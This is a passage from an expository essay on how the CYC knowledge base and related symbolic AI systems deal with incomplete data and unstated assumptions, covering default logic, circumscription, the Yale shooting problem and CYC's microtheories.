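The rule predicts a country of residence for all five people. Its support is the number of predictions that the store confirms, which is two. Its standard confidence is the support divided by the number of predictions, 2/5 or 40 per cent. This measure counts Dinesh and Emi against the rule although nobody knows where they live, so in effect it makes the closed-world assumption that facts missing from the store are false.

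Galárraga and colleagues proposed the partial completeness assumption instead. If the store lists at least one country of residence for a person, the program treats the list as complete. If it lists none, the program assumes nothing. Chloe still counts against the rule, because France is on record and Canada is not. Dinesh and Emi drop out of the calculation, and the confidence rises to 2/3, or 67 per cent. The assumption works well for birth dates, since people have only one, but badly for awards. Razniewski and colleagues put Curie's total at 37, so a program that applied the assumption to their sample entry would turn 35 real awards into negative facts.

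To test the measure, Galárraga and colleagues ran AMIE on an old version of YAGO, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia. They checked the new predictions against a later version of YAGO, and samples of the rest by hand against Wikipedia. The ten rules with the highest confidence under partial completeness made 135,000 new predictions, of which 39 per cent were correct. The thirty rules with the highest standard confidence made 113,000, of which 32 per cent were correct. Leaving gaps out of the calculation worked better than counting them against a rule, but most of the predictions were still wrong. The researchers suggested using them as candidates for people to check, which seems the right use for them.

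The measure is the share of correct predictions among people whose residence somebody recorded. It applies to everyone else only if the decision to record a residence did not depend on where the person lived. That is doubtful, because a biographer has more reason to mention a Canadian's residence if it is in France than if it is in Canada.

The partial completeness measure makes the error slightly worse for fame, because builders who record that some people are famous seldom record that others are not. In the invented database of 408,000 people, 400,000 entries include the word "famous" and 8,000 have nothing in its place. The rule "every person is famous" has a standard confidence of 98 per cent. The partial completeness measure ignores the 8,000 blank entries, which raises the confidence to 100 per cent. AMIE would not have reported this rule, because its designers left statements of class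 membership out of their experiments. But the problem will arise whenever people record a property only for the things that have it.

Jonathan Lajus and Fabian Suchanek's 2018 paper "Are All People Married?", which appears on the project page *Mining Incompleteness of Knowledge Bases*, addresses a version of this problem. Everyone has a birth date but not everyone has a spouse, and each is missing from many entries, so a program cannot easily tell which one everyone must have. Their method compares subclasses. If a much larger share of royal consorts than of actresses have a recorded spouse, then probably not all women are married.

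According to Razniewski and colleagues, the method achieved 80 per cent precision and 40 per cent recall. It relies on the recorded facts being a random sample of the true ones. If historians had recorded the birthdays of royal consorts more carefully than those of actresses, the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that some women had no date of birth.

### How skewed real knowledge bases are

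These problems can be measured in Wikidata, a free knowledge base maintained by volunteers, because anyone can download it. Its list of a person's children, for example, usually doesn't indicate whether it is complete. Razniewski, Suchanek and Nutt give the example of Barack Obama in *But What Do We Actually Know?*, where a program could not tell whether his two daughters had unrecorded siblings. Another group extracted the number of children for 86,200 people from text and compared it with the children listed in Wikidata. Razniewski and colleagues report that the list was complete for only 2.65 per cent of these people, or about 2,300.

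The gaps are not random, so they can distort estimated shares more than random gaps would. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined all 6.5 million people with entries on 6 August 2026.

| Property | Share in Wikidata | Share in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, among birthplaces that Kronk could classify | 2.48% | 27.4% |
| Western Europe or North America, among statements of citizenship | 53% | 14% |
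| Female, among people with a stated sex or gender | 28.71% | About 50% |
| Czech, among people with a stated language | 7.4% | About 0.15% |

The figure for rural birthplaces probably exaggerates the skew. Kronk could not classify the birthplaces of another 508,270 people, often because the places had no coordinates, which villages are more likely than cities to lack. If all those places were rural, the rural share would be 23.6 per cent, much closer to the world figure but still below it. On the other hand, Kronk compared people from all periods with a single present-day baseline, and most people in earlier centuries were born in the countryside.

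The proportion of people a program infers to be heterosexual depends heavily on how it treats missing entries. Only 15,240 people, or 0.23 per cent, had an entry for sexual orientation, and 24.5 per cent of those were heterosexual. If a program generalises from these entries, it concludes that three-quarters of people are not heterosexual. If it assumes that everyone without an entry is heterosexual, the heterosexual share rises to 99.85 per cent. The surveys that Kronk used for comparison suggest about 88 per cent. Neither method comes close to that figure because editors mostly mention orientation when it is not the one that readers would assume.

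Kronk also tested whether the gaps were random and found that they were not for any property examined. For gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation, the gaps seemed to depend on other things in the entry, such as how many Wikipedia pages the person had. A program can partly correct for such gaps by giving more weight to the kinds of people whose entries are usually incomplete. For ethnicity and sexual orientation, the gaps seemed to depend on the missing answer itself, and a program cannot correct for gaps of that kind using only the data in the database. The tests could not establish which properties had which kind of gap. They also covered only statements missing from existing entries, not people who have no entry.

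Several reasons combine to leave those people out. Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of Wikidata in *Filling in the Blanks?* and separated the gaps that its editors create from those they inherit. Wikidata admits only notable people, which excludes most people with everyday jobs. The shortage of women seems to come mainly from society and from the sources that editors use. The editors do seem responsible for the thin coverage of non-Western artists, since Western artists typically have four times as many statements, a gap that their numbers and importance do not explain.

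Ripoll and colleagues suggest that an inherited gap may not be a gap in the usual sense. This view is sensible for an editor deciding what to fix, but the gap's origin makes no difference to a program drawing conclusions about the world, because P(recorded | F) combines every stage from being noticed to being typed in.

A program might try to detect from its own data that people are missing. One method borrows from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones they catch the next day. In a knowledge base, each edit counts as a catch. If the knowledge base has D members of a class, and recent edits touched n different members, f of them only once, the estimated true size of the class is D / (1 − f/n). For example, if the class has 180 members and edits touched 100 of them, 10 only once, the estimate is 200, so about 20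 are missing.

In tests on Wikidata, estimators of this type reached the right total for five of eight classes. They assume that each edit is a random draw from the world. If a database covered only celebrities, its editors would keep returning to the same ones, and the estimate would make the class of people look nearly complete.

### When generalising from a sample is sound

CYC's conclusion went beyond its sample, as all induction does, and to that extent it was no worse in kind than most of what people believe about the world. The same store of famous people supports some generalisations well. Everyone in it has a heart, and a program that concludes that everyone else has one too is correct, because people are not chosen for an encyclopedia by whether they have a heart. In the formula, if P(recorded | F) and P(recorded | not F) are equal, they cancel, and the share of people with F in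 the store is the same as the share in the world, apart from chance variation.

Generalising can also be safe for other reasons. A chemist can generalise from the melting point of one piece of pure copper without a random sample, because there is good reason to think that all pure copper melts at the same temperature. Generalising is also safe when the database contains the whole class. Razniewski and colleagues mention United States senators, for whom Wikidata gives good statistics on age, gender and profession. A program that finds few women among the senators of some period can correctly conclude that the Senate had few women then. It would go wrong only if it treated the senators as a sample of Americans.

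People who read an encyclopedia rarely conclude that everyone is famous, because they already know that its editors chose people for being notable. They also know neighbours, colleagues and relatives, almost none of whom appear in it. CYC's builders entered a good deal about Napoleon, but there is no sign that they entered why he was included when most people were not.

Someone could have entered the missing background assumption. The most obvious repair, an assertion that few people are famous, blocks only one conclusion and leaves the program free to make the same mistake about wealth or foreign travel. An assertion that the people in the knowledge base are there because they are well known would help more, because the program could then treat as unreliable any generalisation about a property that goes with fame. But it would also need information about which properties those are, such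 as that having servants goes with fame and having a heart does not. Lenat wanted to enter just this kind of everyday knowledge, so the example gives his thesis some support, although the assertion that makes the knowledge useful is about the knowledge base and not about people.

Razniewski and colleagues recommend something similar for new knowledge bases, with a box for editors to tick when they have finished recording a topic. A program could use the ticks to identify complete lists, but not to work out why the incomplete ones include some entries and leave out others. People often don't know this either. Anyone could guess that Wikidata has too many celebrities and too few villagers, but before Kronk counted, hardly anyone would have guessed that it has about fifty times too many Czech speakers.

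## Rules that hold only under unstated conditions

CYC concluded that a melted statue was still a statue because someone had written a rule that was true of every case they had in mind, and the program applied it to a case they had not considered. A representative sample of the world's statues would not have prevented the error, because CYC did not derive the rule from a sample.

### The statue and the razor, step by step

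Neither story came with the assertions that CYC used, so both derivations below are reconstructions. They show how an engine that only deduces could get from plausible premises to the reported result. For the statue, it might have reasoned like this:

1. S is a bronze statue.
2. Every bronze statue is a statue and a bronze thing.
3. If a bronze thing melts, it remains the kind of thing it was.
4. S melts.
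5. S is a bronze thing (from 1 and 2).
6. S remains the kind of thing it was (from 3, 4 and 5).
7. S was a statue (from 1 and 2).
8. S is still a statue (from 6 and 7).

Each inference is valid, so the error must be in a premise. Premise 3 is at fault because it holds only for kinds that depend on a thing's material and not on its shape, such as "bronze" and "metal", but not "statue", "bell" or "coin". Its author was presumably thinking of ingots and scrap, and of the kind "bronze". The same error could have arisen without anyone writing premise 3 explicitly. If the entry for bronze recorded that its members survive melting, and someone filed bronze statues under bronze, the statues would have inherited that property.

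The razor derivation has a different ending:

1. Fred is a person.
2. No person has an electrical part.
3. Whatever a person is holding is part of that person.
4. Fred is holding an electric razor.
5. An electric razor is electrical.
6. The razor is part of Fred (from 3 and 4).
7. Fred has an electrical part (from 5 and 6).
8. Fred is not a person (from 2 and 7).

The last step uses modus tollens, which Cycorp's *Glossary* defines as concluding "not A" from "not B" and "A implies B". Here A is "Fred is a person" and B is "Fred has no electrical parts".

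The conclusion contradicts premise 1, so the five premises cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which one to give up. CYC's question cast doubt on whether Fred was a person. A human would blame the rule about holding things, which works for finding the razor but not for deciding what Fred is made of. The rule that people have no electrical parts also needs a condition, because a pacemaker patient has one. If the builders corrected only the rule about holding, CYC would count Fred as a person but still not the patient.

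In classical logic, the obvious repair for the statue makes matters worse. If the builders add an assertion that anything that loses its shape stops being a statue, the old derivation still works, so the engine derives both that S is a statue and that it is not. Every statement then follows from the contradiction. To avoid this, the builders would have to find the rule about bronze and add the missing condition to it.

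### The qualification problem

McCarthy called the difficulty of listing all such conditions the qualification problem. In his 1980 paper on circumscription, he gave the example of a rowing boat, which you can use to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A programmer can add these conditions and others to the rule, but any reader will be able to think of another.

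In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When McCarthy objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. McCarthy rules out bridges, and the solver proposes a helicopter. When McCarthy presents the standard solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak, and later that a sea monster might swallow it.

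The solver is exasperating but makes no logical mistake. A deductive engine likewise cannot prove from the text of the puzzle that there is no bridge or that the boat is sound. McCarthy also gave the example of a car that fails to start because someone has put a potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check for potatoes, and they could not rule out every problem of that kind before setting off.

A rule with unstated conditions leads to false conclusions, but listing every condition would make it almost unusable. Suppose engineers wrote down all 50 conditions for crossing a river by boat. In ordinary logic, the inference engine could apply the rule only after proving all 50. If a user mentions only a river, a boat and two passengers, the engine cannot prove the condition about the rowlocks, so it cannot conclude that the passengers can cross.

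People avoid this by assuming that the boat is sound until something suggests otherwise. A course at the University of Texas at Austin introduces the idea with a game-playing program's rule that a friend can be trusted "unless", followed by empty brackets where the exceptions would go. To use such a rule, a program needs a way to proceed without knowing all the exceptions.

### Default rules

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding statements to a knowledge base never reduces what an engine can derive from it, as the textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains. Default rules need a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can invalidate an old conclusion. A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, and should withdraw that conclusion when the fact that Tweety is a penguin is added.

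Reiter, who had earlier defined the closed-world assumption, published a logic for such rules in 1980. He would write the default about birds like this:

Bird(x) : M Fly(x) / Fly(x)

The M means "it is consistent to assume", so the rule lets the program conclude that x flies if x is a bird and nothing else the program accepts as true contradicts this.

Suppose the only fact in the store is Bird(Tweety). Nothing contradicts Fly(Tweety), so the engine infers it from the default rule that birds fly. Someone then adds Penguin(Tweety) and a strict rule that no penguin flies. Fly(Tweety) now contradicts the store, so the default no longer applies, and the engine infers that Tweety does not fly without anyone having to edit the rule about birds.

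The engine also only had to find no contradiction, not prove that Tweety wasn't a penguin, an ostrich or a dead bird. In effect, it makes the closed-world assumption about exceptions, treating any exception it cannot prove as nonexistent. This suits knowledge that people leave unstated, and researchers still use default logic to handle such knowledge. *Understanding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (2024), which concerns arguments with unstated premises, uses classical logic for what a text states and default logic for what it leaves implicit.

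McCarthy's circumscription gets a similar result from ordinary formulas and a predicate "ab", for "abnormal". In the version he published in 1986, the birds and penguins would look roughly like this, where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies":

- bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)
- penguin(x) → bird(x)
- penguin(x) → ¬flies(x)

From these formulas and bird(Tweety), ordinary logic yields nothing about flying, because Tweety might be abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. If A(ab, z) stands for all the axioms together, the circumscribed theory is:

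A(ab, z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃q [A(p, q) ∧ p < ab]

Here z stands for the other predicates, "flies" and "penguin", which may change while the engine shrinks the set of abnormal things. p < ab means that everything in p is also in ab, but not everything in ab is in p. The formula therefore requires that no smaller set of abnormal things satisfy the axioms.

If the engine knows only that Tweety is a bird, the set of abnormal things can be empty, so Tweety flies. Once someone adds penguin(Tweety), Tweety cannot fly. A normal bird would fly, so Tweety must be abnormal, and the smallest possible set contains only Tweety. An odd side effect is that until someone mentions a penguin, the engine concludes that there are none, since any penguin would be an unnecessary abnormality.

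McCarthy also had to specify how a thing was abnormal. A penguin is abnormal for a bird in that it cannot fly, but not in having feathers. With a single "ab", every other default about birds would also stop applying to Tweety because Tweety cannot fly.

Defaults can also conflict. If the rule about penguins is also a default, one rule supports the conclusion that Tweety flies and the other that Tweety does not. In Reiter's logic, the program then has two extensions, which are sets of beliefs it can reach by applying defaults until no more apply. Most people would follow the rule about penguins, because penguins are the narrower class. Bastiaanse and Veltman (2016) set out the general pattern. If A's are normally E, S's are normally not E and S's are normally A, then by default something that is both an A and an S is not E.

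Preferring the default for the narrower class would not have given the right answer about the statue. Suppose CYC had one default that bronze things stay the same kind of thing when they melt, and another that statues stop being statues when they melt. Both apply to a bronze statue, but neither class contains the other, because there are wooden statues and bronze doorknobs. CYC would need another basis for choosing the default about statues.

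### The Yale shooting problem

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, of Yale University, published an example in which every default is reasonable but the program still cannot reach the obvious conclusion that a man dies. The man is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. Loading a gun makes it loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him. Another default is that whatever is true before an action remains true after it, unless the case is abnormal. Without that default, the builders would have to state separately that waiting does not unload guns, change the colour of the walls or move the furniture. AI researchers call the difficulty of avoiding these statements the frame problem.

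Any reader concludes that the man dies. But the axioms allow two histories, each with only one exception to the rule that things stay as they are:

| After this action | Intended history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Gun loaded, man alive | Gun loaded, man alive |
| Wait | Gun loaded, man alive | Gun unloaded, man alive |
| Shoot | Man dead | Man alive |
| The one exception | The man's life ends at the shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

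In the unwanted history, the gun comes unloaded while nobody is doing anything. The shot is then harmless, so the man's survival needs no exception. Neither history's set of exceptions contains the other's, so both are minimal. Circumscription yields only the conclusion that either the man died or the gun came unloaded. Default logic produces one extension for each history and gives no reason to choose between them. McDermott had helped to found the study of nonmonotonic logic, but in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, published the same year, he argued against the programme of writing down common sense as logic.

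Other researchers kept the approach but changed the rule for choosing between histories. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the history in which exceptions happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun, since the intended history has no exception until the shot. The rule works badly for reasoning backwards, as Henry Kautz showed with a parked car. The owner leaves it in the morning and returns in the evening to find it gone. A program that postpones every exception concludes that a thief took it just before the owner came back.

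A more successful group of answers relied on causes. Something changes only if an action causes the change, and waiting causes nothing. In 1991 Reiter put this into a form that needs no defaults when the program reasons:

loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun stays loaded and the man dies.

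This is a good solution to the problem that Hanks and McDermott posed, but it assumes that the builders have listed every action that can unload a gun. If a witness reports that the man survived, Reiter's axioms contradict the report, while the original defaults would at least have suggested that the gun came unloaded. The method can also reproduce CYC's error when applied to statues. Suppose the builders forget about melting and write that something is a statue after an action if the action was casting it, or if it was already a statue and the action was not smashing it. The engine correctly deduces from their axiom that a melted statue is still a statue.

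### How CYC weighs arguments

CYC's builders at first gave each assertion a numeric certainty, such as 0.99982, but later abandoned most of these numbers. Lenat explained in 1995 that nobody knew the true probabilities, only that they were high. Builders of expert systems had habitually adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would narrowly override another. This becomes unmanageable with dozens of people and hundreds of thousands of rules. Any two numbers can be compared, so changing a rule's number to settle one conflict also changes its rank against every other rule.

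Under the system that replaced the numbers, the builders can state that one assertion is less likely than another, or leave the two unranked. The engine collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. An argument is a chain of assertions that leads to the conclusion or to its denial. For the statue, a repaired CYC might find these:

- **For:** S was a bronze statue, and bronze things remain what they were when they melt.
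- **Against:** S has lost its shape, and anything that loses its shape stops being a statue.

If the store also contains an assertion that the rule about shape outranks the rule about bronze, the engine concludes that S is no longer a statue. The rule about bronze still works for ingots, and the engine does not derive every statement from the contradiction, as a classical engine could. Without a ranking or some other reason to prefer one argument, the engine can only leave the question open.

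The choice between arguments thus becomes one more piece of knowledge that someone has to enter. Ramanathan Guha, one of Lenat's main collaborators, defended this design in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc* (1990). He expected the best way of choosing between extensions, or of preferring one default to another, to keep changing. CYC therefore held those choices in the knowledge base, where the builders could revise them, and kept the underlying logic simple and, they hoped, fixed. The builders could then handle something like the Yale shooting problem by entering a preference for the intended history instead of devising a new logic, but that preference might have exceptions of its own.

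CYC also gives each assertion a truth value. The main ones are "monotonically true" and "default true", with matching values for false statements, and anything else is "unknown". Cycorp explains that "monotonically true" means only that the assertion has no exceptions at present, which is weaker than the certainty a reader who knows logic would expect. According to Cycorp's *Strength*, a new assertion starts out as currently exceptionless, and its status changes when it gains an exception. It is then "default true", which Cycorp's *Default true* defines as assumed true in all cases unless there is evidence to the contrary.

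Builders who are sure of an assertion can declare that it will never have exceptions, and CYC then rejects any that someone tries to add. This is the only one of these labels that expresses certainty. It stops people from carelessly adding an exception to a rule of arithmetic, but using it for almost any rule about statues, birds or people would be a mistake.

Knowing that A is less likely than B does not help a program judge whether three weak arguments outweigh a strong one, or how unlikely a plan is when it depends on many unlikely steps. If each of five independent steps has a one in ten chance, the whole plan has a one in 100,000 chance, but a program with only rankings cannot calculate this. This may be part of the reason CYC could propose a plan involving a thousand dolphins trained by al Qaeda at the Hoover Dam, although no published account of that episode shows how it ranked the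 idea. CYC's builders did keep numbers for cases where they had statistics, but there are no statistics for a plan like this.

### When nobody entered the exception

These mechanisms handle only exceptions that someone has entered. Before anyone entered an exception for the melted statue, CYC would have found one argument in favour and none against. It accepts an unopposed argument, however weak. Default logic and circumscription give the same result, because both assume there is no exception unless the program can prove one.

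The Texas course gives the example of a program that should withdraw its conclusion that a bird can fly when it is told that the bird has a broken wing. A user can supply that fact at the time, but somebody must already have entered the rule that birds cannot fly with broken wings. Without the rule, the program records the injury and still concludes that the bird can fly.

Users cannot tell from CYC's labels that a rule has such gaps. According to Cycorp's *Monotonically true*, the program's browser displays a white ball next to an assertion without exceptions. The rule about bronze would have had a white ball before anyone noticed the trouble with statues. The assertion that a mother is older than her child would have had one too, unless somebody had declared it permanently free of exceptions. The ball shows whether anyone has found an exception, which depends partly on how hard people have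 looked.

A builder may suspect that a rule has exceptions without being able to name them. CYC has a marker for such rules, displayed in its browser as "has unspecified exceptions". Cycorp describes the marker as essentially only documentation, a placeholder for exceptions that someone expects to add later. It could still be useful if the program showed users when a conclusion depended on a marked rule. But builders would mark only the rules they doubted, so the marker would not help with the rules that nobody doubted, which cause the worst surprises.

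The engine may also fail to find an exception that is in the knowledge base. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the project had given up complete inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency, so CYC does not derive everything that follows from its assertions. If an argument against a conclusion takes many steps, the engine may run out of time before reaching it. CYC then draws the conclusion as if nobody had entered the exception.

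Lenat (1989) wrote in *When Will Machines Learn?* that the project needed an adequate way to handle "the 99%" of common cases in everyday life. He was discussing how to represent time, belief and similar matters, and did not estimate how often CYC's rules were right. Still, if a conclusion depends on 20 rules that each hold 99 per cent of the time, and their exceptions are independent, all 20 hold only about 82 per cent of the time. Most everyday questions involve shorter chains of rules and rarer exceptions. But Lenat had started the project because programs failed on unusual cases, such as a skin-disease program being asked about a rusty car, and builders are least likely to have entered exceptions for such cases.

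## Contexts as a record of what is assumed

Whoever entered CYC's rule that bronze things survive melting was probably picturing a foundry or a scrapyard, where the rule needs no exception for statues because people care about the metal and not its shape. CYC's main technical method for handling unstated assumptions was to record such settings. Its builders put each assertion into a microtheory, also called a context, and could state that context's assumptions once instead of repeating them in every rule.

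CYC had no contexts for its first five years. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalled that it became steadily harder to fit every fact and rule into a single world. In 1989, when the knowledge base passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts. Guha built most of the context mechanism, and his 1991 doctoral thesis came from this work.

Even the innocuous rule "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" depends on unstated conditions, and Lenat listed more than two dozen of them. For example, the person must have a free hand and must not be a baby or be running a marathon. The wind must be weaker than a hurricane, the umbrella must already have been invented, and the rain must not be ammonia. Many of these conditions also apply to the rule that you should wipe your feet on the mat when it is raining, so a context for modern everyday life can state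 them for both rules.

Contexts also let the knowledge base hold statements that would otherwise contradict each other. In Lenat's 1995 progress report, the assertion that you can usually see people's noses belongs to a context with adequate light, while "You cannot see anything" belongs to a context of total darkness.

### Inheriting and lifting

The basic formula is ist(c, p), which means "p is true in context c". McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, took this notation from Guha's thesis because Guha had already built it into CYC. Two men named Holmes show how it works:

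- ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective)
- ist(US legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice)

The number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and 1 in the context of legal history, where Holmes is the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. The judge's mother's maiden name would be Jackson even if everyone had forgotten it. In the stories, the maiden name of Holmes's mother has no value, so a program that treated it as unknown might waste time looking for it.

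To reason inside a context c, a program enters it and takes its assumptions for granted. If p and "if p then q" are both true in c, the program can infer q there. When it leaves the context, it keeps ist(c, q), which says that q is true in c, and not q itself.

Contexts form a hierarchy, so the builders can enter a rule about sporting events once and have it apply to baseball games and to professional baseball games. McCarthy wrote this inheritance as a default rule, with "ab" for "abnormal":

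specializes(c1, c2) ∧ ¬ab(p, c1, c2) ∧ ist(c2, p) → ist(c1, p)

If context c1 is a special case of context c2, any statement that is true in c2 is also true in c1, unless there is reason to treat it as an exception.

A statement moved in any other direction usually has to change, and a lifting rule specifies how. Lenat imagined a context for infantry combat that assumes everyone mentioned is a male soldier. It contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". In a military context that includes women, the rule becomes "almost every man over 30 has a wife". In a civilian context that assumes only men, it becomes "almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". A context that makes neither assumption needs both conditions: "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". Without these conditions, CYC would generalise from male infantry soldiers to everyone.

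### Are there vampires in Transylvania?

Lenat said that the world of *Dracula* has real vampires but is otherwise 99.9 per cent like ours. The contexts below are invented examples of how the scheme could handle the novel, not entries from CYC.

| Context | Inherits from | Assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | None | Nobody is in two places at once. Anyone who stands in front of a mirror in good light has a reflection. |
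| Fact | Everyday life | There are no vampires. |
| *Dracula* | Everyday life | Dracula is a vampire. Dracula lives in Transylvania. |

In a single store, "Dracula is a vampire" would contradict "there are no vampires". Here the two statements are in separate contexts, and neither context inherits from the other, so the engine never uses both statements together. If a user asks whether there are vampires in Transylvania, the engine answers yes in the context of *Dracula*, because Dracula is a vampire and lives there, and no in the context of fact.

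The engine can also lift the novel's answer into the context of fact by adding its assumption as a condition: "If the events of *Dracula* happened, there are vampires in Transylvania." The statement is harmless because the condition is false. Lenat treated the beliefs of the Heaven's Gate cult the same way. Within the cult's context, a UFO is hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp, but a newspaper would report this only with the condition "if the cult's beliefs are right".

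The engine still has to determine which context the user means. A student writing about the novel needs the answer "yes", while a tourist asking about the real world needs "no", and both may type the same question. Asking in the wrong context can produce nonsense as well as wrong answers. In the context of fact, an engine can prove both that all vampires fear garlic and that none do, because no vampires exist to make either statement false.

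Lenat suggested that when a question doesn't specify its context, CYC could return a set of answers, each paired with the context in which it holds. That would serve both the student and the tourist. It is less helpful when the knowledge base has thousands of contexts, as CYC did by 1998, and many of them lead to different answers.

### Twelve dimensions

At first CYC had one main link between contexts, which meant only that one was more general than the other. Lenat came to think this too vague. The same link would connect the United States in the 1920s to the United States in the twentieth century, which covers a longer period; human activities to animal activities, which include more kinds of participants; and Newtonian physics to naive physics, which is less accurate. A program with only this link cannot distinguish these relationships.

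He proposed describing each context by its position on twelve dimensions. His group had listed more than 100 possible dimensions, then repeatedly merged the two most closely related until no close pairs remained.

| Dimension | What it makes explicit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The period in question | The 1920s |
| Type of time | The kind of occasion | Just after eating |
| Place | The particular location | Paris |
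| Type of place | The kind of location | In bed |
| Culture | What sort of people the assertions are about | Computer hackers |
| Sophistication and security | Who could understand the content, and who may see it | Staff with access to salary records |
| Topic | The subject | Shipwrecks |
| Granularity | Which sizes and details matter | Nothing smaller than a US state |
| Modality, disposition and epistemology | Whose beliefs, wishes or fictions these are | The beliefs of US Army officers |
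| Argument preference | Which of two conflicting arguments wins | Experts' arguments over novices' |
| Justification | Why people accept the assertions | Faith |
| "Let's" | Temporary suppositions | "Let X be a person" |

Some of these dimensions expose assumptions that few people would think to state. CYC included the assertion that the contiguous United States is one continuous piece of land, which is false if Catalina Island counts as part of it. The assertion is acceptable in a context that ignores anything smaller than a state, and the granularity setting records that limit.

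Even ten settings on each dimension would give a trillion possible contexts, so the builders would name very few of them. They would instead describe a context, such as daytime driving in rural America in the 1920s, by its time, type of time, place, type of place and topic. They would state any other assumption, such as an unusual air pressure, separately.

Even the time dimension needs more than a date. If Billy falls and sprains an ankle, he is probably still in pain ten seconds later but not two years later. Lenat wanted each assertion to have a rough curve for how quickly it stops being true, usually inherited from its context. The builders would also have to distinguish what is true throughout a period from what is true at some point in it. If Fred owned Spot from 1945 to 1950, "Fred owns Spot" and "Fred does not own Spot" are each true at some point in the 1940s. A context for things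 true at some point in that decade would contain both, and Lenat warned that CYC must not use most of its rules of inference there.

### What contexts cost

Lenat proposed the twelve dimensions because the first version of the scheme had disappointed him. Lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases of it. Writing out a context's assumptions therefore brought little immediate benefit, and Lenat admitted that the builders did very little of it, even though the assumptions were the point of the scheme. Many of CYC's microtheories must have been groups of assertions that seemed to belong together, with no list of assumptions to explain why.

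Dividing the knowledge base into contexts also kept the inference engine from using some of the knowledge in it. Suppose one context contains the rule that rain makes roads slippery, and another contains the fact that it is raining in Austin. If a user asks about Austin's roads from a third context that cannot import both, the engine cannot combine them to conclude that the roads are slippery.

The main drawback of contexts was that builders had to choose one for every assertion they entered. According to Lenat, contexts made assertions shorter and kept similar ones close at hand to copy and edit. But choosing the right context could take longer than composing the assertion, and a careless choice led to wrong answers that someone later had to trace. Builders who ignored the problem put everything into a few enormous contexts, such as the one for human activities, which brought back many of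 the difficulties of a single store. Lenat gave no figures for the time saved or lost, but his judgement that the gains were insufficient is fairly strong evidence, because he had good reason to present the mechanism favourably.

He suggested, as a rough optimum, that a store of n assertions should have √n contexts with about √n assertions each. A million assertions would then need a thousand contexts of about a thousand assertions each. A builder would have to choose among a thousand contexts for each new entry, unless software narrowed the choice.

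Outsiders also had trouble with the result. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran described problems in applying ResearchCyc, a version of CYC licensed to researchers, to web searches in *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (2007), and published a longer study of the system, *Usability of upper level ontologies*, in 2010. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) cited their finding that the hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in places, and asked whether this was a feature, an unavoidable result of CYC's design, or carelessness that someone should clean up. To find everything assumed in a context at the bottom, a user would have had to check every level above it. Davis added that, by all reports, newcomers found CYC hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect.

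Another worry is that dividing CYC into microtheories undermines the project's purpose. Yuret (1997), in *Microtheories*, pointed out that Lenat had set out to build one large knowledge base instead of a hundred expert systems. Dividing it risked exposing each microtheory to Lenat's own criticisms of expert systems. If the contexts can't draw on each other, CYC could hold facts about cars in one and skin disease in another but be unable to infer that a car cannot have measles. Inheritance reduces this risk, since both contexts can share a parent context containing the rule that only living things fall ill.

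### Unnoticed assumptions

A lifting rule can attach only the assumptions listed for a context. If nobody has listed the condition that the wind is not too strong, the umbrella rule is lifted into a context about hurricanes without that condition. CYC then recommends an umbrella, the same mistake it would have made without contexts.

The *Dracula* example has a gap of this kind. In the novel, Jonathan Harker notices while shaving that the Count has no reflection. If the program classifies Dracula as a person, it applies the rule about mirrors to him and concludes that he has a reflection. Someone who had read the book would have to enter the exception.

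Lenat accepted that nobody could list all the assumptions. At any moment, he wrote, people wrongly believe they have found them all, like programmers who think they have fixed the last bug. But he argued that the builders don't need a complete list. They can often see that two assertions belong in the same context without knowing exactly what both assume. When a wrong answer later exposes a missing assumption, they can state it once for the whole context.

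This is an advantage over repairing rules one at a time, but somebody has to recognise that the answer is wrong. It also works only for assumptions that nearly all the assertions in a context share. People who cannot use their arms are an exception to the rule about umbrellas but not to the one about wiping feet, so that condition has to be part of the umbrella rule. Such exceptions have exceptions too. Lenat noted that in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an enchanted umbrella might not need anyone to hold it.

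McCarthy thought that the context of a conversation could not be described completely, because nobody could list everything the speakers take for granted. He did think some microtheories were simple enough for this, such as a small theory of which blocks are on top of which.

Choosing the context is a harder problem, since the choice often depends on the same common sense that contexts are supposed to organise. Lenat listed seven things that people share when they understand each other, but his paper dealt mainly with two, general knowledge of the world and common-sense rules of thumb. He left the other five, which include what the speakers have just said, their situation and what they know about each other, to a separate theory of conversation. Yet CYC would mostly need those five to work out whether a student or a tourist was asking about Transylvania.

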